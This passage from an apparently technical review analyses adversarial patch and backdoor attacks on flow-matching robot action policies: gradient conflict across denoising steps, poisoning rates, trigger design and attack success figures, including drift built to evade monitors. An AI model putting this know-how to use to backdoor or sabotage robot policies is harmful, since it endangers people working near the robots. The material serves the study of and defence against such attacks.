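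The ratio is always 1.00 for a single step and falls as the window widens, reaching 0.45 when the loss covers all ten steps. Ten perpendicular gradients of equal length would give 0.32, so the ten gradients here still point in slightly similar directions on average. If they have equal lengths, a ratio of 0.45 means the average cosine between two of them is about 0.11.

### Removing the conflict

To test whether the conflict weakens the patch, Tae and Lee removed part of it with PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). PCGrad checks each pair of gradients and leaves them alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

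$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

In the example with two gradients of length 1, this raises the survival ratio from 0.57 to 0.82. The table shows the results for the patches.

| Steps in the window | Survival ratio, plain sum | Survival ratio, PCGrad | ASR, plain sum | ASR, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77% | 100% |
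| 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

PCGrad improved the attack at every width, which is good evidence that how the gradients combine matters. It is weaker evidence that conflicting gradients cancel and leave too little signal.

One difficulty is that the gradients cancel little at three and five steps. If the three gradients had equal lengths, a ratio of 0.94 would imply an average cosine of about 0.83 between them. No pair could then have a negative cosine, so PCGrad would have had nothing to remove. But PCGrad did change the ratio, so either the lengths differ a good deal or the gradients conflict only in some rounds of optimisation.

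Another difficulty is that DRIFT updates its patch using only the sign of each number in the summed gradient, moving the corresponding colour value up or down by a fixed 0.01. A gradient that shrinks to 57% of its length without changing direction produces the same update, so cancellation can weaken the patch only by changing the direction of the sum.

If the gradients have equal length, the survival ratio equals the average cosine between their sum and each gradient. At three steps, this puts the sum about 20° away from a typical single-step gradient. If the gradients' entries are roughly normally distributed, a 20° turn reverses about 11% of the signs. The angle is about 28° at five steps and 63° at ten, where about 35% of the signs would differ. A turn that large makes a large loss of strength at ten steps easy to understand, but a large loss at three steps is more puzzling because each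 of the three gradients leads to a highly effective patch when the optimiser follows it alone.

When two gradients have equal length, PCGrad lengthens their sum without changing its direction, so an update based on signs would stay the same. When the lengths differ, PCGrad gives the shorter gradient more influence. For example, if the lengths are 10 and 1 and the cosine is again −0.35, the first direction has ten times the weight of the second in the plain sum, but only 2.3 times after PCGrad. If the test used DRIFT's normal update, PCGrad may have helped by rebalancing the steps rather than by restoring a lost signal.

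That reading fits the original theory from Yu and colleagues, who say that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own because their sum still points in the direction that improves the total fastest. They expect harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss has high curvature, because a step that looks good for the dominant task can then hurt the other task more than one would predict from the gradient. Tae and Lee report the angles between their gradients but not the lengths or the curvature.

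*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's updates do not follow a clear objective and that its success depends on processing the tasks in random order. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always the right correction. A patch made with PCGrad may therefore stop the robot more effectively without scoring higher on the summed loss. One could check this by evaluating DRIFT's one-step patch on the three-step loss. If it scored higher than the patch optimised for that loss, the optimiser must have failed to find a good solution. If it scored lower, the three-step loss must reward changes that do not stop the robot.

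### How much of the weakness does conflict explain?

The size of the effect at three steps is uncertain, since the plain sum scored 92% in the PCGrad test but averaged 77.5% in the main experiment. Tae and Lee don't report the number of seeds or a standard deviation for the PCGrad test, and the improvement from 92% to 100% could easily be luck if it comes from one run of each method. The improvement from 77% to 100% at five steps is more convincing, though it also lacks a reported number of seeds and standard deviation.

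At ten steps, PCGrad raised the survival ratio to 0.74, but the attack still failed on more than two-thirds of the tasks the policy could otherwise complete. Tae and Lee say that PCGrad cannot fully eliminate severe conflicts over long windows.

Conflict between steps cannot be the only problem, because patches optimised for a single late step also fail, and their losses have only one term. Four of the ten terms in the widest window are single-step losses like these, for steps 6 to 9. PCGrad can stop them from opposing the early terms, but it cannot make them useful for optimising the patch. If their gradients are small, it may even increase their influence.

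A diffusion model's weight gradients also conflict across denoising steps, although Tae and Lee call the conflict "unique to input-space optimization". Hang, Gu and colleagues (2023) had already found this in image generation, in *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy*. When they fine-tuned a model on one narrow range of steps at a time, such as steps 100 to 200 out of 1,000, it often improved on neighbouring steps and got worse on distant ones. Weighting the steps differently reduced the conflict and made training 3.4 times faster.

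Conflict slowed the training of those models, but they still learned to denoise at every step. So the important difference is probably that the optimiser can resolve the conflict when it is training a set of weights but not when it is optimising a patch.

### A network can distinguish the steps

Black and colleagues' π0 converts the flow time $\tau$ into sine and cosine values, which a small network combines with each noisy action before passing the result to the action expert. *π0.5* (2025) describes a more direct use of $\tau$, in which a separate network processes $\tau$ alone and passes the result to every layer of the action expert, where it scales, shifts and gates the layer's internal signals. According to *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these adjustments depend only on $\tau$, not on the image or instruction, and the parts that compute them hold about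 28% of the action expert's parameters.

Suppose an attacker wants the velocity for one number in the chunk to rise at the first step and fall at the last. Training can change how the network uses $\tau$, so that the same image produces both responses. A patch attacker has only one colour value for each point in the patch. If a brighter red improves the loss at the first step and a darker red improves it at the last, the attacker must choose one or compromise between them.

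A patch's effect still varies from step to step because the action expert uses the stored encoding differently as $\tau$ changes, but the patch attacker cannot alter the weights that cause this variation. The backdoor attacker can also adjust far more values. FlowHijack trains LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to the model's existing ones. π0's action expert has a width of 1,024, and an adapter of the size FlowHijack uses there would contain about 65,500 trainable numbers for a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, compared with 3,072 for the whole patch.

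Widening the window therefore adds little to a patch attack. The patch affects every step whether or not the loss covers it, and covering more steps places competing demands on the pixels. A backdoor's loss has to train the network to respond at each flow time. What the network learns near $\tau=0$ may not carry over to $\tau=0.3$, because it can distinguish the two times.

### Too little gradient or too little coverage?

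An and colleagues explain their result differently. They say a narrow window does not provide "adequate gradients" for learning the malicious velocity field, and Tae and Lee repeat this explanation.

FlowHijack's loss makes it unlikely that a narrow window simply gets too little training. The loss samples the flow time $\tau$ uniformly from the attacker's chosen window and averages the error over those samples. Narrowing the window from 0.4 to 0.1 leaves the number of samples unchanged, and the weight of the backdoor loss stays at 0.05. The samples are spread over a quarter of the range, so each flow time inside the window gets four times as much training.

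There could still be a shortage if each draw taught the network less. Consider a perfectly trained policy with one correct action $A$, and an offset attack whose target is $A+\delta$. At flow time $\tau$, the policy's velocity for a partly denoised chunk $x$ is $(A-x)/(1-\tau)$, while the malicious velocity is $(A+\delta-x)/(1-\tau)$. The initial error is therefore

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\tau}$$

The extra velocity is smallest near pure noise, where more time remains to cover the extra distance. Averaging its square over a window from 0 to $\tau_0$ gives $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(1-\tau_0)$, which is $1.11\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ for a window of 0.1 and $1.67\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ for a window of 0.4. The signal at the start of training is therefore about a third weaker for the narrow window. That seems far too little to explain why one backdoor usually fails and the other always works, especially after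 30,000 training steps.

The backdoor loss's limited coverage is a better explanation. With $\tau_0=0.1$, this loss gives the network no malicious target for most of the path from noise to action. The only other loss on triggered images is the regulariser, which is zero if the network outputs its normal velocity, so it does not train the network to continue the attack above $\tau_0$.

An and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations by training the network for longer with the narrow window. If the backdoor stayed weak after the network had fully learned the malicious velocities inside that window, the problem would be the window's coverage.

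### A one-dimensional example

A made-up example shows what could happen when the malicious field stops partway through denoising. The action is a single number $x$, which starts as a draw $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution. The malicious field pulls $x$ towards −1 until flow time $\tau_0$, and then the benign field takes over. In this example, both fields are perfect, which a trained network's would not be.

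The malicious field moves $x$ in a straight line from $\varepsilon$ towards −1. When the benign field takes over, the number has reached

$$x(\tau_0)=(1-\tau_0)\,\varepsilon-\tau_0$$

If the only correct action is +1, the benign velocity is $(1-x)/(1-\tau)$, the velocity needed to reach +1 in the time left. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the malicious field lasts until $\tau_0=0.8$. At that point $x=-0.7$, and the benign velocity is $1.7/0.2=8.5$, which takes $x$ to +1. The attack fails for every noise draw and for any $\tau_0$ below 1.

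**Two benign targets.** Now suppose that +1 and −1 are equally common in the demonstrations, like passing an obstacle on the right or the left. The ideal velocity is then a weighted average of the directions to the two targets, as *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) shows for any finite set of training examples. *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching* (2026) gives the weight of each target $a_i$ in the same convention for $\tau$. It is proportional to

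$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\tau a_i)^2}{2(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

Substituting +1 and −1 and simplifying gives the benign velocity

$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)-x}{1-\tau}$$

At $x=0$ the velocity is zero, because the two targets pull equally. A path cannot cross that point, so a positive number ends at +1 and a negative number at −1. Without an attack, every positive noise draw leads to +1. The attack changes that outcome if it makes $x$ negative before the benign field takes over, which requires

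$$(1-\tau_0)\,\varepsilon-\tau_0<0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{\tau_0}{1-\tau_0}$$

Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$. The probability that $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and the threshold is $\Phi(\tau_0/(1-\tau_0))-\tfrac12$. Half of all draws are positive, so dividing by one half gives the share of positive draws that the attack flips:

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_0}{1-\tau_0}\right)-1$$

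π0's ten-step sampler would give the same shares, since none of its steps would carry the number across zero under the benign field. The last column of the table shows the result if the malicious field continues for one more step.

| End of malicious field, τ₀ | Positive draws flipped if below | Share flipped | Share flipped with one more malicious step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9% | 20% |
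| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 50% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 87% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A noise draw of 0.5 shows how an early error can grow. In the ten-step sampler without an attack, the value shrinks to about 0.35 at $\tau=0.4$, then rises to 1. If a malicious field runs until $\tau_0=0.4$, the value is −0.1 at that point, and the benign field then takes it to −1. The gap between the two runs grows from 0.45 at $\tau=0.4$ to 2 at the end. If the malicious field stops at 0.2 instead, the value is still positive and the benign field takes it to +1, so the early error disappears.

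The benign field brings paths near the middle together until $\tau$ is about 0.38, then pushes them apart. Theorists call a related change speciation. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as the time when denoising paths separate and commit to different classes of data. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) treats the same process as a division of the space of noisy data by where each path ends.

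The value of 0.38 is close to FlowHijack's window of 0.4 by coincidence, because it depends on placing the targets at +1 and −1. If the targets were at +2 and −2, the change would come at about 0.17, and a malicious field lasting until 0.4 would flip 82% of positive draws. If they were at +0.5 and −0.5, the change would come at about 0.61, and the same field would flip 26%.

### What the example leaves out

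In both versions of the example, as in FlowHijack, redirecting only the first few steps is unreliable, but neither version reproduces FlowHijack's success with a window of 0.4. With one target, the late benign steps undo the attack completely. With two targets, the redirection often lasts, but −1 is also a correct action, so the robot would pass the obstacle on the other side and still complete its task.

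The case with one target is probably closer to the benchmark tasks. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, looked for separate clusters of actions in flow policies trained on other robot tasks. They chose ambiguous situations, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push from either side, and found a single cluster each time. Replacing a randomly generated action with the average of 64 generated actions lowered success rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. If the policy had learned distinct options, that average would often fall between them. They also fine-tuned π0 on all 130 LIBERO tasks to predict an action directly, without noise, and it performed about as well as the flow-matching version. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) likewise found little evidence of distinct actions for the same observation in standard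 robot simulations.

FlowHijack's window experiment used the offset attack, which makes the policy miss the object. Missing the object is not a valid way to do the task, so a perfect velocity field would remove the offset in the late steps. FlowHijack describes the field above $\tau_0$ as "largely unperturbed". If that were true and the field were close to perfect, the attack should have failed on tasks with one correct action. Its success suggests that the late steps also learned to aim for the offset, or that they do not correct errors as an ideal field would.

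A trained network could easily extend the malicious response beyond the window. Nearby flow times have similar encodings, and Hang and colleagues found that training on one range of steps can improve the steps around it. A window ending at 0.4 might therefore affect steps 5 and 6 as well. Even one extra step can make a large difference, as the last column of the table shows, although with one target the malicious response would have to last until the final step. The network might also learn a simple rule that applies at every flow time, such as treating a scene with the trigger as one where the object is slightly to the left. A wider window would make such a rule more likely, because a response confined to the window would have to hold over more of the path and then change abruptly.

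The late steps may also preserve an error without having learned anything malicious. Black and colleagues mention an earlier view that an image generator only needs to pass its input through when little noise remains. If π0's late steps work somewhat like this, they will mostly keep the action the early steps formed, even if it no longer fits the scene.

An experiment on image generators shows that the window's position matters as well as its width. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested a backdoor in Stable Diffusion that makes a fixed patch appear in the generated image. The attack worked every time when it trained only the noisier 60% of the steps, but it never worked with either of two kinds of trigger when it trained only the final 40%.

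A backdoor active only at late steps fails because of how the attacker trains the network. The one-dimensional example misses this because it assumes a perfect malicious field, which would take every number to −1 even if it were active only at the end. The training inputs are mixtures of noise and the malicious target, so at a late step they already look much like that target. The network therefore learns to finish a nearly complete malicious image, but not to turn a normal image into a malicious one. In use, it reaches the late steps with a normal image, which it was never trained to change into the target. *Backdoor Sentinel* offers a simpler explanation, in which late steps adjust only fine detail and cannot change what the image shows.

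This mismatch does not arise at $\tau=0$, because the input is pure noise in both cases. A window that starts there and extends far enough trains the network on the same partly denoised actions it will receive along the malicious path. FlowHijack's wide window may work because it covers a continuous path from the start. Measuring the velocities on triggered images above $\tau_0$ would show how much of the remaining path the network has learned to redirect.

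## Does the contrast hold for other policies and attacks?

The evidence that backdoors need a wide attack window and patches a narrow one comes from one backdoor, FlowHijack, and one patch, DRIFT. The two attacks differ in more than whether the attacker changes weights or pixels, and some of the other differences could produce this contrast by themselves.

| | FlowHijack | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chosen action | The largest possible change in velocity |
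| What appears in the image | An ordinary object that the attacker does not optimise | A patch optimised for the purpose |
| Partly denoised chunks used in the loss | Mixtures of noise and the malicious action | Chunks from the policy's own denoising |
| Window | A continuous range of τ, sampled at random | A sum over whole denoising steps |
| Length of optimisation | 30,000 updates of the weights | 500 updates of the patch |
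| Attack success rate | Share of tasks that fail | Share of clean success lost |

The scoring formulas cannot explain the contrast, because converting FlowHijack's scores to DRIFT's formula barely changes them. The units cannot explain it either. Converting $\tau$ to denoising steps is uncertain by about one step, since a range ending at $\tau=0.1$ only just reaches the start of the second step, but FlowHijack needed more than three steps and DRIFT needed one. The source of the partly denoised chunks is also unlikely to be the cause. A wider DRIFT window sends gradients back through more denoising steps, but so does a loss on step 5 alone, and patches optimised that way broke nearly every task.

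Tae and Lee gave every window the same 500 updates. Wide-window patches may need more because their loss has more terms. Longer runs would show whether they catch up.

### Could the attacker's goal explain it?

An and colleagues varied the window only for the offset attack, in which the malicious action is the normal action plus a small shift $\delta$. Suppose the network outputs the malicious velocity until $\tau_0$ and the normal velocity $A-\varepsilon$ afterwards, without correcting the error. The finished chunk is then

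$$A+\tau_0\,\delta$$

The robot gets a tenth of the intended shift $\delta$ with a window of 0.1 and two-fifths with a window of 0.4. If the gripper starts to miss objects at about a fifth of $\delta$, the failure rate would rise with the window much as it did in FlowHijack, even if the network learned its malicious velocities perfectly. A larger $\delta$ should then work with a narrower window, which would be easy to check. DRIFT has no such limit, because its loss pushes the velocity as far from normal as the patch allows.

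When an attack targets a chosen action, the malicious velocity $A^*-\varepsilon$ for a given noise draw is also the same at every flow time, so covering more denoising steps repeats the same target. DRIFT's loss instead rewards a change in any direction at each step. A patch can therefore score well by pushing the velocity one way at the first step and another way at the third, even though the two changes partly cancel in the finished action.

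The cube-lifting tests by Chen, Xue and Chen show how much the attack's goal can matter when the loss covers the whole range of steps. Noise recomputed for each image cut the robot's success rate to 2% when they targeted a chosen bad action, but only to 62% when they tried to make the policy's predictions worse. With one fixed noise pattern on the same policy, the targeted attack was weaker than the untargeted one, and the robot succeeded 94% of the time rather than 80%.

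The type of trigger could explain FlowHijack's side of the contrast. Its window experiment probably used the upside-down cup, since the result at 0.4 exactly matches the main result for that kind of trigger. A cup is unlikely to disturb an unpoisoned policy, so steps outside the window may behave normally. DRIFT's patch, however, can disturb all ten steps, including those the attack's loss does not cover.

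Researchers could separate these explanations by optimising a patch towards a chosen action on a frozen π0 and varying the attack window. If wider windows helped, the attacker's goal would explain at least part of the contrast.

### An attack that gains from covering every step

Pan, Guo and colleagues found that a test-time attack can benefit from a loss over all denoising steps. Their Tau-Path Coupled Attack (TPCA) alters the whole camera image that π0.5 receives, and recomputes the alteration each time the robot replans, which is after every five actions. The largest per-pixel limit they tested was 3/255, or about 1.2% of the colour range.

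Each alteration takes 40 rounds of optimisation on a loss with two main terms. The endpoint term measures how far the next five actions move from those the policy would produce with a clean image. The path term measures the change in velocity, averaged over all five denoising steps used to run π0.5 ($K=5$).

The table compares TPCA with an otherwise identical attack that leaves out the path term. Each cell gives the result with the path term, then without it. "Drop" is clean success minus success under attack, and "shift" is the average displacement of the actions in the policy's own units.

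| LIBERO Spatial task | Budget | Drop | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (main test) | 3/255 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.91 / 1.41 |
| Task 1 (main test) | 2/255 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 1.43 / 0.94 |
| Task 1 (main test) | 1/255 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| Task 2 | 2/255 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.63 / 0.39 |
| Task 2 | 1/255 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.17 |
| Task 3 | 2/255 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.54 |
| Task 3 | 1/255 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.18 |

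The path term moved the actions further in 57 of 58 paired comparisons, but its effect on task failure is less certain. On the main task, the difference at 2/255 is one or two episodes. The difference at 1/255 is larger, with TPCA doing better on six of the eight random seeds and equally well on the other two. On the other two tasks, neither attack caused many failures at 1/255, and the path term's advantage at 2/255 was 0.13 on one and 0.04 on the other.

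### Why the path term may help

The finished chunk is the starting noise plus the average of the velocities at the $K$ steps. If the clean and attacked runs start from the same noise, the change in the chunk is therefore the average change in velocity:

$$\Delta A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Delta v_k$$

The chunk can move no farther than the path term, because the length of an average of vectors cannot exceed the average of their lengths. It moves that far only if the velocity changes at all the steps point the same way. On the main task, TPCA's action shift was 96% of its measured path shift at 3/255, 93% at 2/255 and 75% at 1/255. If Pan and colleagues measured both shifts over the same actions, the alteration pushed the five steps in nearly the same direction at the two larger budgets.

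This may explain why covering more steps helped TPCA and hurt DRIFT. DRIFT's multi-step loss adds up squared velocity changes, so it can grow even when the changes cancel in the finished action. Changes that cancel don't increase TPCA's endpoint term, so that term steers the optimisation towards changes that add up. Adding an endpoint term to DRIFT's three-step loss would test this explanation.

### Does TPCA contradict DRIFT?

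TPCA shows that covering every step can help a test-time attack. But the path term covered all five steps in every experiment Pan and colleagues report, so they never tested a loss on the first step alone, which might have done better than either of their attacks.

Fooling the policy is also easier for TPCA than for DRIFT's universal patch, because TPCA's alteration has to work for only five actions in one scene. TPCA can adjust about 150,000 colour values in a 224×224 image, each by a tiny amount, compared with 12,288 in the patch that Tae and Lee used on π0.5. With so many values to adjust, one alteration may be able to work at different denoising steps that would require conflicting changes to a single patch.

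The attack without the path term made π0.5 fail almost every time at 3/255. Its main loss applies to the finished actions, as does that of the adapted UADA, whose universal patch averaged an attack success rate of only 30.5% on π0.5. A loss on the finished action can evidently guide an optimiser well when the attacker needs to fool the policy in only one scene at a time.

Universality may not fully explain that gap, because the two attacks also differ in the area they alter, the number of denoising steps and the number of actions in the loss. Universal patches also don't always need a first-step loss. Yin and colleagues made effective ones for smaller flow-matching policies by backpropagating through the full denoising chain. A clearer comparison would use one model and test each loss, first-step and all-step, with both a universal patch and an alteration recomputed for every scene.

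### What about diffusion policies?

An and colleagues left diffusion policies to future work, and no published attack on a diffusion policy appears to have varied which denoising steps its loss covers. The most relevant results come from DP-Attacker, which draws denoising steps at random.

Like DRIFT, DP-Attacker's fixed noise pattern is universal and, in one version, has no target action. That version reduced a policy's success rate from 92% to 4% at fitting a square nut over a peg, but only from 100% to 80% at lifting a cube. Chen, Xue and Chen optimised the pattern on batches of 64 examples, so each update probably combined gradients from many denoising steps. A universal attack can therefore work on a diffusion policy even with a full window. However, their pattern covered the whole image, which gave it more freedom than a small patch.

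DRIFT's first-step loss has no direct equivalent in a policy that predicts noise. At the first step, the input is pure noise, and the network has to output that same noise. It can do this without the camera image, so altering the image may hardly affect the prediction.

A small error in the predicted noise can still have a large effect on the action. With flow matching's straight-line mixture, a predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ implies the velocity

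$$\hat v=\frac{A^\tau-\hat\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

An error of 0.05 in the noise becomes a velocity error of 0.5 at $\tau=0.1$, but only about 0.06 at $\tau=0.9$. DP-Attacker's loss measures the squared error in the noise, so it gives the early steps much less weight than a loss on the velocity would. A fair test of DRIFT's finding would have to convert the noise errors to velocity errors first. It would also have to test samplers with and without fresh noise at each step, since added noise could change what happens to an early error.

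### Evidence from image and video generators

Researchers have varied which denoising steps they attack in other diffusion models, and the most effective steps seem to depend on what the attacker alters. *BadWorld* (2026) describes an attack that alters the visual context from which world models generate video. The attack damaged the video much more when it concentrated on early denoising steps than when it drew steps evenly from the whole range.

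*Make the Most of Everything* (2025) describes a method that adds faint noise to photographs to disrupt models later fine-tuned on them. The paper reports that summing gradients from several parts of the denoising range made the optimisation steadier and the attack stronger than using one randomly chosen step per update. DRIFT uses the same early step every time, so this result does not directly contradict it.

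Late generation steps can matter more when the attacker alters training images. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined poisoned images used to teach an image generator a new concept. The harmful signal was strongest at low to middle noise levels, which generation reaches after its noisiest steps. Training only at higher noise levels gave much better results, unless the levels were extremely high.

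A likely reason is that training adds noise to the altered picture, which hides a faint alteration at the noisiest steps. A robot policy adds noise to the action and uses the camera image as conditioning, so an alteration to the image is not obscured by added noise, even at the first denoising step. BadWorld also alters the conditioning, so its result is the better guide to robot policies.

### Optimising weights and inputs together

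FlowHijack retrains the weights around a fixed trigger, while DRIFT optimises a patch without changing the weights. An attacker who can change both the weights and the input could optimise them together. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang et al., 2020) studied this combination in image classifiers and found that each kind of change made the other more effective.

Pang and colleagues' method alternates between adjusting the input to suit the current model and adjusting the model to suit the new input. Altering the input makes the attack easier to see, and altering the model causes mistakes on other inputs. They scaled each effect so that 1 is its size when the attack succeeds by that change alone.

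On a classifier of skin lesions, an input change with a penalty of 0.2 gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis a probability of about 0.25, compared with about 0.4 for a model change with the same penalty. Optimising both together, with a penalty of 0.2 each, raised the probability above 0.8. On traffic signs, accepting an input penalty of 0.05 reduced the model penalty by more than 0.48.

They explain the savings geometrically. To misclassify an unaltered input, the attacker must push the model's decision boundary out far enough to enclose it, and any other input inside this bulge changes class too. Moving the input partway towards the boundary allows a smaller bulge. If the bulge is a shallow cap of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, its volume is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power $(d+1)/2$. In 99 dimensions, reducing the height by 5% leaves $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of the volume.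 Real decision boundaries are not spheres, and the measured savings were much smaller than this formula would give for images with thousands of dimensions.

The classifiers produce an answer in one pass, so these experiments have no denoising steps to compare. If the same reinforcement occurs in flow-matching policies, a backdoor with an optimised trigger might work with a narrower window than FlowHijack uses, because the trigger would already disturb steps that the backdoor loss does not cover.

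### Has anyone tried this on action policies?

Other researchers have optimised triggers and retrained action policies to respond to them, but apparently without alternating repeatedly between the two steps, as Pang and colleagues did. In Sparse Poison, Huang and colleagues first freeze the policy and optimise the texture, position and size of a trigger object, then fix the object and train the policy to respond to it. Syeda and Elmahallawy likewise optimise their triggers on a surrogate model before using them to poison SmolVLA's training data. In both cases the trigger cannot adapt to the retrained weights.

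The attack on vision-language models in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) follows the same order. It optimises the trigger against a frozen image encoder, then freezes the trigger and trains the encoder, although the paper describes the method as finding a balance between the two.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) came closer to simultaneous training in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, where they trained a generator of printable floor patches alongside a navigation policy for a small wheeled robot. On the real robot, a patch produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. Clean success was 89.1%, compared with 91.1% without a backdoor. However, the generator was trained to predict noise added to example patches, not to control the robot. The policy also learned by trial and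 error and does not generate actions by denoising.

Sparse Poison's first stage could help answer the question about attack windows without any joint training, because it optimises an input for a frozen π0 using a target action and a flow-matching loss. Varying the range of $\tau$ in that stage would show whether an attacker who changes only the input to get a particular action needs one denoising step or many.

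## What can each attack make a robot do?

Many attacks succeed if the robot fails at its task in any way. Others force one particular action, such as opening the gripper, or a whole sequence of actions that the attacker has chosen. Live steering, in which a person directs the robot while it runs, gives the most control. More control is generally harder to achieve, because fewer of the robot's possible mistakes count as a success.

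### Task failure

Tae and Lee designed DRIFT only to make the robot fail its task. In FlowHijack, An and colleagues chose a malicious action for the robot but still counted any failed task as a successful attack.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need the policy's weights. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) considers an attacker who can neither read nor query the policy but has the public vision-language model that its developers started from. The attacker optimises a patch on that model. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a textured ball 3 cm across that disrupts VLAs, in simulation and in the real world, when placed in the workspace.

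In the benchmark *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tested three backdoors, one of them their own, and six test-time input attacks on the same three models and four LIBERO suites. The table shows some of the results as percentages, averaged over the suites.

| Attack | Type | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Image patch | The task fails | 100 | 39.5 | – |
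| TMA | Image patch | The task fails | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| RoboGCG | Altered instruction | The arm stays still | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| FreezeVLA | Altered image | The arm stays still | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |
| BadVLA | Backdoor, object trigger | The task fails | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| TabVLA | Backdoor, visual trigger | The arm stays still | 97.0 | 73.8 | 94.0 |
| BackdoorVLA | Backdoor, object and phrase | The robot performs a chosen sequence | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

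The test-time attacks were much less effective on the two newer models, while BadVLA worked almost every time on all three. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the way each model turns actions into tokens. Another likely reason is that researchers had developed most of these attacks on OpenVLA, whereas a backdoor attacker trains the malicious behaviour into the target model. DRIFT's near-total success on π0 shows how effective an attack can be when it is designed for a particular kind of model.

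None of the three models generates actions by denoising, so the benchmark cannot show how the two kinds of attack compare on flow-matching policies. The scores also measure different outcomes, and some include ordinary failures. For example, TMA scored 99% on SpatialVLA's Long tasks, but SpatialVLA models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed at most 23% of those tasks even without a trigger.

### Small errors that add up

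SilentDrift makes a robot fail by narrowly missing its target. It relies on the small errors described earlier, which build up until the policy can correct them at its next observation. At the rates Black and colleagues used for π0, an error of 1 mm per action would grow to 1.6 cm over 16 actions or 2.5 cm over 25.

Xu, Shang and colleagues trained the policy to start drifting when the gripper came within 15 cm of the object. On π0, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 88.2% on Goal to 96.9% on Object. On VLA-Adapter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, ASR averaged 93.2% and clean success fell from 96.6% to 95.3%.

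Their results support the chunk-based explanation. ASR rose substantially when the robot executed chunks of four actions instead of one at a time, then levelled off for longer chunks. They attribute this plateau to LIBERO's short tasks, but it may also have occurred because further drift makes no difference once the gripper has missed the object. The attack worked poorly when the trigger appeared only 5 cm from the object, because too few actions remained for the error to build up.

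The drift increases smoothly so that monitors and people inspecting the demonstrations are less likely to notice it. A constant offset was about as effective, so the smoothness helps only with concealment. The smoothness may not hide the end of the attack, because in the published formula the curve sets the extra movement per action, which is greatest when the drift ends. The arm's speed would then change abruptly unless the task ended at the same moment.

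Xu, Shang and colleagues tested SilentDrift only in simulation. They chose a direction for the drift, but their attack success rate measures lost task success, not whether the arm moved in that direction.

### A forced action

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open the gripper too early in response to a trigger, so that the robot drops whatever it is carrying. They first released the attack as TabVLA, the name that AttackVLA uses.

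DropVLA's attacker can change some of the training data but cannot see the model or control its training. Xu, Li and colleagues changed the gripper command from closed to open in a few demonstrations. The model trained on overlapping chunks of eight actions from each demonstration, so they changed several consecutive commands to keep it from learning contradictory responses.

In the backdoor test, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted an object. The attack succeeded if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds, and episodes in which the robot never lifted anything were excluded. Unlike most formulas for attack success rate, this separates the forced action from ordinary failure. With a visual trigger, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time when 5% of the demonstrations were poisoned and 98.7% when 0.31% were poisoned, or about one demonstration out of 432. Without the trigger, the backdoored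 models completed at least 98.5% as many tasks as a clean model.

The reported reaction time of 7–9 milliseconds is harder to interpret. Xu, Li and colleagues describe 2-millisecond control steps and a limit of 220 steps per episode, which would give the robot less than half a second to complete the task. The 2-millisecond steps are probably the simulator's internal updates rather than actions chosen by the policy.

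A trigger word in the instruction was less reliable. It worked every time with 5% poisoning, but at 0.31% its average success rate fell to 31.2%, with a standard deviation of 53.1 points across three training runs. Those figures imply that it worked in one run and hardly at all in the other two.

The visual trigger also had to stay in roughly the same part of the image. Changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it from the corner to the centre reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. This is a problem for an attacker if the robot's camera moves, because a stationary object then changes position in the image. On a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, with a small cube as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

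Test-time attacks can also force an action. FreezeVLA made the arm stay still in 60–95% of trials, depending on the model, without changing any weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a patch intended to push a VLA with fixed weights towards any action the attacker specifies.

### A chosen sequence

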